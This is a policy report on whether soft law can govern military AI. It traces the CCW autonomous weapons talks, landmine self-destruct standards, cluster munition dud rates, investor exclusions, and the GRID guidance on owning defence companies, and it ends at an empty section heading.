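# Non-binding rules for military AI: investor guidance, fail-safe standards and whether they can replace a treaty

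## What non-binding rules are, and where the treaty talks stand

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, carry out an attack without a further human decision. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014, but in December 2026 they still had no mandate to negotiate a binding text. Investors, companies, researchers, UN bodies and groups of governments have written their own rules. These include guidance for funds that own arms makers, design standards for weapons, terms of use for AI models and declarations of principle. None of them creates a duty under international law. It is unclear whether they change what armies and arms makers do, or whether they could replace a treaty.

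### Soft law, and the law that already binds

Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written rules or commitments that carry no legal obligation. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds nearly all states, including those that never signed a treaty. Domestic law binds the companies and people within a state's jurisdiction, and courts enforce it.

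Strong wording does not make a non-binding rule binding. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The UN voting record lists 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. Six of the nine states believed to hold nuclear weapons voted no. An Assembly resolution of this sort is a recommendation, so the demand placed no legal duty on them or on the states that voted yes.

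Existing law already applies to military AI. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These duties apply whatever tool the attacker uses. A UN expert group concluded in 2023 that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of AI-based weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Governments that want no new rules also accept this obligation.

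IHL also applies at the design stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to conduct a legal review, which determines whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In March 2026, experts in Geneva were working on a draft whose section on safeguards opened with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, asked them to delete the phrase. The coalition wanted the whole section to become law and pointed out that weapons reviews are already a legal obligation. When a voluntary text lists an existing duty among its good practices, readers may think the duty is optional.

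### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a small explosive drone, is one example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles until its sensor picks up the right kind of radar signal, then dives into the transmitter without anyone approving that particular target. The Harpy dates from well before the current wave of AI, so a rule about autonomous weapons and a rule about AI do not cover exactly the same systems.

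The definition matters because it sets the reach of any treaty. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

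A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, gathers satellite images, drone video and other feeds on a shared map and marks objects that may be targets. An officer then chooses whether to strike. Maven falls outside the draft definition because a person makes that choice. How much the officer contributes depends on how much time and information they have, and on whether they have the authority to say no. An officer who approves a long list of recommendations at a few seconds each formally makes the decisions but may exercise little judgement. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would leave this practice to general IHL and any voluntary rules.

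### The treaty talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to this framework, each restricting a particular kind of weapon and binding only the states that accept it. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not bind a country that stayed out.

The parties decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes only if no party objects. This rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also gives each of them a veto.

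Progress has been slow. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The Fifth Review Conference created the formal expert group in 2016, a decision that the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) cites as the basis for the group's work since. The parties endorsed 11 guiding principles from the group's early work. By the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, some states were frustrated. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states, among them Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said that the result of the experts' latest session "disappointed us deeply".

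In 2023, states postponed the dispute over legal force by giving the experts a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as those that did not. The Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" that the group revised over 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

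Support for moving from drafting to negotiation grew during the talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions, counted more than 70 states that held this view. They supported negotiating "an instrument", which does not commit them to a binding one.

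The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported an agreement by 128 countries, though consensus means only that no participating party blocked it. In den Bosch presented the contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of the session. The report characterises the weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and covers responsibility and accountability. It also calls for human judgement and control in their use, and for measures to reduce risk at each stage of a system's life, on the basis that users can understand a system's effects in different circumstances.

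Governments remained far apart, according to the same transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It asked for a negotiating mandate and warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and it wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Britain hoped for a next step with broad support and China hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", but neither called for a binding text.

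States brought those positions to the Seventh Review Conference. It was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting ends, and the experts are to recommend one or the other.

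Official statements differ on how much the conference achieved. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the new mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Both descriptions are fair. Experts who spent three years on "elements of an instrument" have made progress, since they may now draft the instrument itself. But the document they produce in 2028 could still be soft law, and a Swiss news agency report, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (Blick, 2026), described a binding agreement as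 out of reach for now.

The usual count of states that wanted a binding treaty is 98, and it comes from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts them in its headline as supporters at the conference's mid-point. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test. According to the Swiss report that Ziegler quotes, nearly 100 countries favoured negotiations. The conference works by consensus, so there was no roll-call vote to settle the number. It is safest to read 98 as the number of states willing to negotiate a binding text, some more keenly than others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

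Jurist names two opponents, the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law already governs the technology. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

### The wider debate in the General Assembly

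The UN General Assembly in New York votes by majority, so no single state can block a text there, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports far more support than the 98 in Geneva, but for a text that commits a government to much less.

A separate set of resolutions deals with military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The Assembly adopted one in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing this one, arguing that it risked leading to global governance of the field, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution required little of states. It set up informal exchanges for them to share views on existing and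 emerging proposals for norms, according to the text quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States and non-governmental organisations met for these exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. This was the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee, the Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, adopted a follow-up resolution that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Committee texts normally go on to the full Assembly for a final vote. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) describes the plan and notes that states have yet to agree, in this or any parallel process, on what outcome they want. The dialogues are meant to take up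 that question. Groups of governments have also issued texts outside the UN, notably the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the documents of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI.

The two UN tracks therefore run side by side until the end of 2028. The narrower one may produce a treaty if no state objects. States have not agreed what the broader one, which covers nearly all military uses of AI, should produce.

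### What companies owe: the UN Guiding Principles

The rules described so far address states, but private firms build much of the software. The reference point for firms is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the political scientist John Ruggie drew up and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give states a duty to protect people from abuses by business, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies for people whom business harms. A company meets its responsibility through due diligence, which means looking for harm that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its products and business partners, acting on what it finds, tracking the results and reporting on them. For a maker of targeting software, this extends to what a customer does with the product after the sale. The commentary to the principles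 adds that firms operating in armed conflict should respect the standards of IHL. The principles are soft law and no tribunal enforces them, but parts of them have since become binding. France made due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, and the EU followed with a directive in 2024, although the directive as adopted left out the distribution of weapons once a government has authorised their export.

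### How a voluntary rule can change conduct

Without legal force, a rule on military AI could still plausibly influence behavior in four ways, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

Investors can influence a company through its access to capital. If enough of them refuse to hold its shares or debt, which the industry calls exclusion, the remaining investors can ask for a higher return, making it more expensive for the company to fund its growth. Investors can instead keep their holdings and press for change through votes, resolutions and private talks, which is known as stewardship. Neither approach has much effect on a firm that relies on government contracts and rarely needs new money, and exclusion fails if other buyers readily take up the shares. A young company that raises funds every year or two should be easier to influence than an established arms maker.

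A purchase contract can make a voluntary rule legally enforceable. A defence ministry might copy a published standard for testing or fail-safes into a contract, and a supplier who ignored it would then be in breach. Sellers can also set conditions, as when a software company supplies its product only for certain uses. In both cases the rule is enforceable only between the buyer and the seller, and they can agree to drop it. Governments are almost the only customers for weapons, so they have more bargaining power than sellers unless the product is hard to replace.

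Reputation gives firms and governments a reason to keep public promises, because journalists, employees, allied governments and campaigners can compare their conduct with what they promised. A firm that breaks its promise may lose staff or customers, and a government may lose some standing. But this depends on outsiders finding out, and much military software is secret, including how operators use it in combat. Reputational pressure is therefore likely to work better on a company's published policies than on an army's practice.

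Adoption into later law is slower and potentially the most lasting. Drafters usually borrow definitions and procedures that governments and companies are already used to. France's due diligence law is one example. The CCW experts' text, which was written without deciding its legal force, would be another if its paragraphs ended up in a protocol. Soft law may also contribute to customary international law if states follow it widely and come to regard it as obligatory. All of this depends on someone with the power to make law wanting it.

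### Five questions for comparing rules

Voluntary rules differ so much in form that it is hard to compare a fund's exclusion list with a declaration by governments. Both can be assessed with the same five questions: who is covered, what is required, who checks compliance, what consequences follow a breach, and how easily the rule can be withdrawn. These questions also apply to binding law. Article 36 is a useful baseline because it is the existing treaty duty that applies most directly to new weapons.

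| Question | The answer for Article 36 legal reviews |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | States that have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and India have not, though the US military reviews its weapons under its own policy. |
| What is required? | A determination of whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method. |
| Who checks? | The state itself. No outside body examines the review, and the state need not publish it. |
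| What does a breach cost? | In principle, the state answers to other states for a violation of international law. In practice they would rarely learn of a careless or missing review. |
| How easily can a state withdraw? | It must give a year's notice, and if it is then at war it stays bound until the conflict ends. |

Article 36 is binding, but it is scarcely stronger than a voluntary rule might be in how easily compliance can be checked or in the consequences of a breach. The public can see more of an investor's published exclusions than of most legal reviews. The treaty's advantage, shown in the last row, is that it is harder to abandon. A company can rewrite its terms of use in an afternoon, and a government can drop a declaration when a minister changes, but a state party to the protocol cannot free itself from Article 36 in the middle of a war.

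## Landmines and cluster munitions: an earlier test of investor bans and self-destruct rules

Governments and investors have already tried several such rules on two older weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Both go on killing civilians long after the fighting, because landmines stay live until something sets them off and many submunitions fail to explode when they land. Governments first set technical limits on how many could stay live, and many of them later agreed to outright bans. After the bans, investors refused to invest in the manufacturers. Treaties backed some of these rules, while others were only a ministry's stated policy.

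### Self-destructing mines under Amended Protocol II

States tightened the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996. The Technical Annex to the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

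To meet both limits, a mine needs a device that blows it up automatically and a back-up that leaves it inert once an essential part, such as a battery, has permanently run out. The self-destruct device must work to remove the danger. The back-up is a fail-safe in the strict sense because the mine becomes inert when the essential part stops working.

Suppose an aircraft drops 10,000 mines that only just comply. Up to 1,000 are still lying there after 30 days, and after 120 days no more than 10 may work. The back-up must disable at least 990 of the 1,000, so it can fail in at most 1% of the remaining cases. In symbols, let *p* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *q* the share of those in which the back-up fails too. The annex requires *p* ≤ 0.1 and *p* × *q* ≤ 0.001, so at *p* = 0.1, *q* can be no higher than 0.01. A better self-destruct device allows a weaker back-up: at *p*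 = 0.02, *q* can rise to 0.05. (This assumes that no mine blows itself up between day 30 and day 120. Late explosions would ease the demand on the back-up.)

Testing the two devices separately can understate how many mines will stay live. A maker might test the back-up on a sample of ordinary mines, find that it fails in 1% of them, and multiply by the 10% failure rate for self-destruction to get the permitted one in a thousand. That works only if the two failures are unrelated. If a single fault, such as a bad batch of electronics, causes both, every back-up failure could occur in a mine that also failed to self-destruct. Then 1% of all the mines would stay live, which is ten times the limit.

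The annex prescribes no test, and a convincing one would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days, a maker would have to leave about 3,000 mines for that long and find none working. Testing 29 mines without a failure would be enough for the 10% limit. Even with full compliance, clearance teams have to find mines with flat batteries because they still contain explosive.

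The protocol makes several concessions to armies. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines are exempt from the limits if troops mark, fence and guard the minefield and clear it before they abandon it. The protocol requires comparable devices in scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". A state could also delay compliance for its existing anti-personnel mines until December 2007, nine years after the protocol took effect.

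Those concessions helped bring in governments that would not accept a ban. The United Nations lists 107 parties to Amended Protocol II, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. None of these five has joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign network, reports that by July 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland had given notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Poland's parliament had approved a withdrawal. These states have also joined Amended Protocol II, so its weaker self-destruct rules will still bind them if they leave the ban.

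### The American 1% limit

The United States tried a similar limit for cluster munitions without a treaty. In June 2008, weeks after other governments had agreed a ban in Dublin, the Defense Department ordered that any cluster munition its forces used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded. Nobody could waive this requirement, according to *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Until the deadline, a combatant commander, one of the senior officers who run US operations, had to approve any use of older types. A month before the order, State Department official Stephen Mull had said the United States wanted "technological fixes" instead of a ban.

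The deadline gave the armed services ten years to buy replacements, and they bought too few. On 30 November 2017, 13 months before the limit would have taken full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan issued a new policy. Commanders may now use munitions that miss the 1% standard in extreme situations, and they may accept such munitions from elsewhere. The military will keep its old stock until it has enough better weapons, with no deadline. New purchases must meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds. The memorandum cited years of underinvestment and adversaries with better weapons, and Shanahan later added a possible war with North Korea. The Monitor's *United States*, a country profile from the coalition's research project, describes the new policy as "widely condemned". But the United States had set the limit itself, so no other government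 had legal grounds to complain.

Since the appropriations act for 2010, US law has barred the sale or transfer of cluster munitions that leave more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". Congress kept this limit for exports after the Pentagon dropped it for its own forces.

That limit was set aside too, but only for the war in Ukraine. In July 2023 the Biden administration began sending Ukraine cluster artillery shells with a dud rate that the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35%, more than twice what the law allowed. The president used a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets him supply aid despite other legal restrictions when he judges that national security requires it. The export limit remained law, and Congress renewed it in March 2024.

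The mine limits and the Pentagon's policy both set a number that engineers are supposed to meet, and differ mostly in what obliges engineers to meet it.

| Question | Amended Protocol II limits | US policy of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | 107 states, and armed groups fighting in civil wars on their territory | US forces |
| What does it require? | At most 10% of mines left after 30 days and 0.1% working after 120, with an exception for guarded minefields | Less than 1% unexploded in any cluster munition used after 2018 |
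| Who checks? | States report to one another each year; there are no inspectors | The Defense Department |
| What does a breach cost? | Talks between states, and prosecution at home for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians | Nothing outside the chain of command |
| How easily can a state withdraw? | With a year's notice, and not in the middle of a war | By a memorandum |

### Claimed and observed dud rates

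A limit on the percentage of submunitions that may fail is useful only if failures are counted accurately. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers of the cluster munitions in US stockpiles claim 2% to 5% of submunitions fail, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported rates of 10% to 30%. One account of Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon put the rate above 70%.

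These differences in failure rate greatly change how many submunitions are left unexploded. US and British forces used between 1.8 million and 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the lower figure, a 2% failure rate would leave 36,000 unexploded, and a 30% rate would leave 540,000. Even a true 1% rate would leave 18,000.

Part of the gap comes from where people count the duds. Submunitions fail more often when they are old, land in mud, catch in branches or hit the ground at the wrong angle, and these conditions are less common on a test range than on a battlefield. Field counts are also imperfect, because clearance teams work where contamination is bad and usually have to estimate how many submunitions an army fired. The true average may lie between the two sets of figures, but even then it would be well above 1%.

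Self-destruct fuses reduced the number of unexploded submunitions less than their makers had promised. The M85, an Israeli submunition with such a fuse, had a claimed dud rate of around 1%. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, examined M85 strikes in southern Lebanon and in 2007 put the rate closer to 10%.

The governments that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2007 and 2008 avoided percentages. Their ban exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and carries both an electronic self-destruct device and an electronic self-deactivating feature. An inspector can check most of these conditions by looking at the weapon and its design papers, without knowing how it behaves on muddy ground.

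The CCW parties made a last attempt at a looser technical rule in 2011. A United Nations draft protocol excluded certain munitions, and its only standard for those states kept was that they "should ensure" the lowest possible rate of unexploded ordnance. The parties could not agree on it. Many had already accepted the full ban and saw the draft as a step backwards.

### Whether "assistance" includes investment

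The convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things. It does not mention financing, so governments disagreed over whether a bank that lends to a cluster munitions maker, or a pension fund that owns its shares, is assisting production.

Campaigners argued that investing in companies that make cluster munitions counts as assisting production, which the convention bans. A factory needs capital, they reasoned, so a state that lets its banks supply it is helping with production. The opposing case is strongest for ordinary shares, because a fund that buys them on the stock exchange pays the previous owner and gives the company nothing. Most arms makers also produce many other things. Germany, Japan and Sweden took the view that the convention does not cover investment. British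 ministers told parliament in 2009 that financing production directly would be a crime but financing it indirectly would not. Other governments have never stated a view on investment, and the Monitor's *Cluster munition ban policy* names Mali as one of them.

Since the members never agreed on a common interpretation, each country's parliament decided for itself. Belgium banned the financing of cluster munitions in 2007, before the convention existed, and countries including Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Switzerland passed laws later. The laws differ in how much they prohibit. Since 2013, Dutch law has barred financial firms from lending to cluster munition makers or investing in their shares and bonds, but firms may hold an index fund in which such companies make up less than 5%. Swiss law forbids all direct financing. It forbids indirect financing, such as buying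 shares, only when an investor uses it to get round the ban on direct financing, which is hard to prove.

The secretariat of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) counts 67 members with national legislation to implement the treaty. Twelve of them, about one in nine of all members, prohibit investment. In the other hundred member states, fund managers have at most a minister's opinion on whether investment is allowed.

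The word "assist" has also caused trouble outside finance. In September 2024 Common Dreams (2024) carried a report that US cluster munitions stored at an American base in Germany had gone to Ukraine, although Germany is a member. A larger case may follow from a plan the US State Department described to Congress in August 2026, to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey using Turkish, American and Bulgarian companies. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) points out that Bulgaria is also a member.

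### Controversial weapons and the exclusion lists

Before any law required it, many banks, insurers and pension funds drew up lists of companies they would not invest in, often using names from specialist data firms. Cluster munition makers were early additions. These lists gave rise to the category "controversial weapons", which now appears in thousands of fund documents.

"Controversial weapons" is an investment industry term with no agreed legal definition. The *Principles for Responsible Defence Investment* (2025), a concept note by a group of investors and specialists, applies it to weapons that treaties widely prohibit because they cause indiscriminate harm or violate core principles of IHL. The term generally covers chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.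 EU disclosure rules for funds list only the first four. Investors disagree most about nuclear weapons, which treaties restrict heavily but do not ban in the same general way. A fund can therefore promise to avoid controversial weapons and still invest in a company that builds nuclear missiles.

Investor bans on these weapons rely heavily on the treaties. An investor who excludes cluster munitions can cite a ban that more than a hundred governments have accepted, and does not have to argue that the weapon is unacceptable. When a treaty loses members, or a new weapon has no treaty, the investor has to make the moral and legal case alone.

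### Textron's exit

Campaigners often cite the American company Textron as proof that exclusion works. Textron made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb which releases 40 small warheads that search for vehicles. It was one of the few cluster munitions that met the Pentagon's 1% standard, so US law allowed Textron to export it, but it had far too many warheads for the convention's exemption. Norway's government fund excluded Textron at the end of 2008, and other European investors did the same.

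In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop production. It said that orders had fallen and that the weapon depended on foreign customers, whose purchases needed US government approval that had become politically difficult to get. This explanation had little to do with shareholders, and events that year support it. A Saudi-led coalition had been dropping the weapon in Yemen, where investigators found warheads that had failed to explode. In May the Obama administration held up further deliveries to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives rejected, by 216 votes to 204, a proposal to ban them.

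Investor exclusions probably played a supporting part in Textron's decision to drop the weapon. Textron kept it for more than seven years after Norway excluded the company, and gave it up once the export market had closed. Of the two pressures, only the blocked sales can explain that timing. By then the product was a small and shrinking business that put some investors off the whole company, so Textron lost little by dropping it. The effects of the exclusions and the blocked sales are still hard to separate, because the stigma that made funds exclude Textron also made politicians reluctant to approve its sales.

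The United States has since found another supplier. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but the campaign group Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that production there has resumed under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department. It also reports evidence that the United States intends to make the weapons itself again. A government determined to have a weapon can pay for its production, which leaves private investors with little funding to withhold.

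### Lithuania's withdrawal and the state of the convention

States can also withdraw from binding treaties. Lithuania's government decided in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions and gave notice that September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No country had previously left a treaty that bans a whole class of weapon on humanitarian grounds. Lithuania had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, but it said it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools" because of the threats in its region, the Cluster Munition Coalition reports.

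A state leaving the convention must give six months' notice and a full explanation. If it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over, as under Additional Protocol I. A government that fears a war therefore has a reason to leave early, as Lithuania did. More than 47 states, the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and 101 Nobel laureates expressed concern or regret. Nobody imposed a penalty, and the convention doesn't provide for one.

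Membership returned to 112 states when Vanuatu joined in September 2025, but Vanuatu, a Pacific island country without a regular army, does not make up militarily for the loss of a state on Russia's border. Another 12 governments have signed without ratifying. Members have kept the main promises well. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), they have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and no member is confirmed to have used the weapons since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. The one open case is Mali, where someone used them in May 2026. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance work, says Mali would be in breach if its army or the Russian force supporting it was responsible.

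The record outside the treaty is much worse. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 recorded the year before. At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine, where Russian and Ukrainian forces both use the weapons. Neither country is a member of the treaty. Eighteen states, none of them members, still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Handicap International reports that in December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour.

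Members met in Vientiane, Laos, for their third review conference from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed a five-year action plan, which CEOBS welcomed for its environmental provisions in *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). The conference condemned any use of the weapons by anyone, according to Heng Ratana, head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency, quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). Cambodia has not joined the convention. Thailand used cluster munitions on Cambodian territory in 2025.

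The convention's own checks are modest. Members must file a report by 30 April each year, and in 2026 only 49 did so on time, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). Five have never filed their first report. No member lodged a formal complaint about another in the five years under review. Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from campaigners' yearly survey, which would exist even if members had no duty to report.

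For military AI, investor bans are harder to copy than self-destruct rules. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so most investors do not class them as "controversial weapons", and a software company cannot always end a military use of its product as cleanly as Textron stopped making a cluster bomb. Fail-safe standards for autonomous weapons face a worse version of the dud-rate problem. A failed submunition stays on the ground, where someone can count it, but a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle leaves wreckage much like that of a correct strike. Failures are also less likely to be independent, because thousands of weapons may run the same software. A situation that makes one weapon fail can make them all fail, along with any back-up that relies on the same sensors.

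## GRID: investors write guidance for owning defence companies

Exclusion lists offer no guidance on the defence companies a fund owns, and several large investors have relaxed their lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In November 2025 a group of investors and specialists proposed common rules for those holdings. Their project, now called Guidance for Responsible Investment in Defence-related companies (GRID), focuses on what happens to a company's products after the sale. The founders accept that some investors will refuse to own arms makers and do not try to persuade them otherwise.

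### From principles to guidance

Daniel Neale has led the project. He heads work on social issues at the Church Commissioners for England, which manages the Church of England's endowment. He is a former conflict-stabilisation specialist with the British military, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The November concept note, *Principles for Responsible Defence Investment*, names a founding group of 19. The group includes staff of the asset managers Schroders, LBP Asset Management and First Sentier and of the Swedish insurer Skandia, two Amundi employees who took part in a personal capacity, and the heads of Heartland Initiative and the EIRIS Foundation, two non-profit organisations that study business in conflict zones. The investors involved manage more than $5 trillion, but none adopted the note as its official position. Three participants from financial institutions withheld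 their own and their employers' names.

The founders left much of the design open and asked other investors how detailed the text should be, whether it should set expectations for investors or for defence companies, and whether "Principles" was the right name. They also described four existing schemes that theirs could copy.

| Existing scheme | What participants must do | Who checks | Drawback the founders saw |
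|---|---|---|---|
| International Code of Conduct Association, for private security firms | Comply with a code | The association monitors its members | Very expensive, and probably works only if outsiders insist on certification |
| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | Apply to join and commit to the principles | Some monitoring, but no audits | Expensive, and needs governments, industry and campaigners to take part |
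| UN Global Compact | Report on progress each year or risk removal | Nobody formally checks how members apply its principles | Less accountability |
| Investor Toolkit on Human Rights and Armed Conflict | Nothing | Nobody | Has little effect unless many investors use it |

By February 2026 investors' feedback had changed the plan. IPE reported that the founders had replaced "Principles" with "Guidance" and would focus on "downstream and relevant operational elements" of defence companies, such as the design, sale, export and misuse of their products. The concept note had proposed a wider range of issues, including pollution from factories and working conditions. The founders decided to address banks and other lenders as well as investors.

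The new name implies a weaker commitment, because an investor who signs up to a principle can break it, while guidance is a method the investor may use or ignore. *Defence needs capital*, a briefing by Travers Smith, a law firm in the project's working group, says GRID "will support, rather than dictate". This suggests something close to the toolkit in the last row of the table. If so, GRID will cover only the investors who choose to use it, nobody will check how well they use it, and they can stop without telling anyone. A fund that said publicly it was following the guidance but didn't would risk some embarrassment.

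A new steering group took over the drafting. In spring 2026 IPE listed Schroders, Amundi, Skandia and LBP Asset Management as confirmed participants. Responsible Investor's *Investor defence principles to rebrand, focus on downstream product use* reported new members from North America and East Asia. Heartland Initiative's president, Sam Jones, is also a member, according to Global Advisory Alliance's *How are US and Canadian institutional investors approaching defence investment?* (2026). Neale told IPE that the group would consult on a draft over the summer and aimed to publish the final version in the autumn. Travers Smith wrote in July that the consultation would begin that month. It is unclear whether the final guidance came out on schedule. The concept note explains why the founders thought investors needed the guidance.

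### Why an export licence is a poor guide

Companies normally need a government licence to export weapons, and many investors have treated that licence as evidence that a sale is lawful and respects human rights. This shortcut appeals to investors because licensing officials can see the contract and read intelligence about the buyer, while investors usually have access to neither.

The founders had several reasons to distrust government licensing of arms sales. Critics of licensing have found poor risk assessments, fragmented oversight and too little monitoring of what buyers do with weapons after delivery. Governments have also approved sales to countries with poor human rights records. Even under a well-run licensing system, a company can comply with every licence it holds and still fall short of the UN Guiding Principles, which expect companies to respect human rights whether or not their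 governments do.

An export licence also covers less than investors need to assess. It applies to a particular export, and the officials who grant it may weigh alliances and jobs alongside the risk of abuse. A company that sells only to its own country's army doesn't need one. When the product is software, officials who approved one version may never examine the updates that change how it behaves.

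The European Commission has suggested that complying with export licensing rules is enough to satisfy the human rights checks in its rules for sustainable funds. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, however, wants companies to carry out their own checks "in all cases, regardless of export licence decisions by States". Travers Smith's *ESG Circular* (2026) advises fund managers to treat the Commission's view as "a helpful starting point rather than a complete answer".

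An investor that fails to meet the UN standard can take on new responsibilities. In June 2024 a group of UN experts warned that financial institutions which did nothing about their ties to certain arms makers could "move from being directly linked to human rights abuses to contributing to them". Under the Guiding Principles, an investor that contributes to harm should help to remedy it, while one that is only linked to harm should use its influence to prevent more but does not owe the victims a remedy.

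### Harm after the sale

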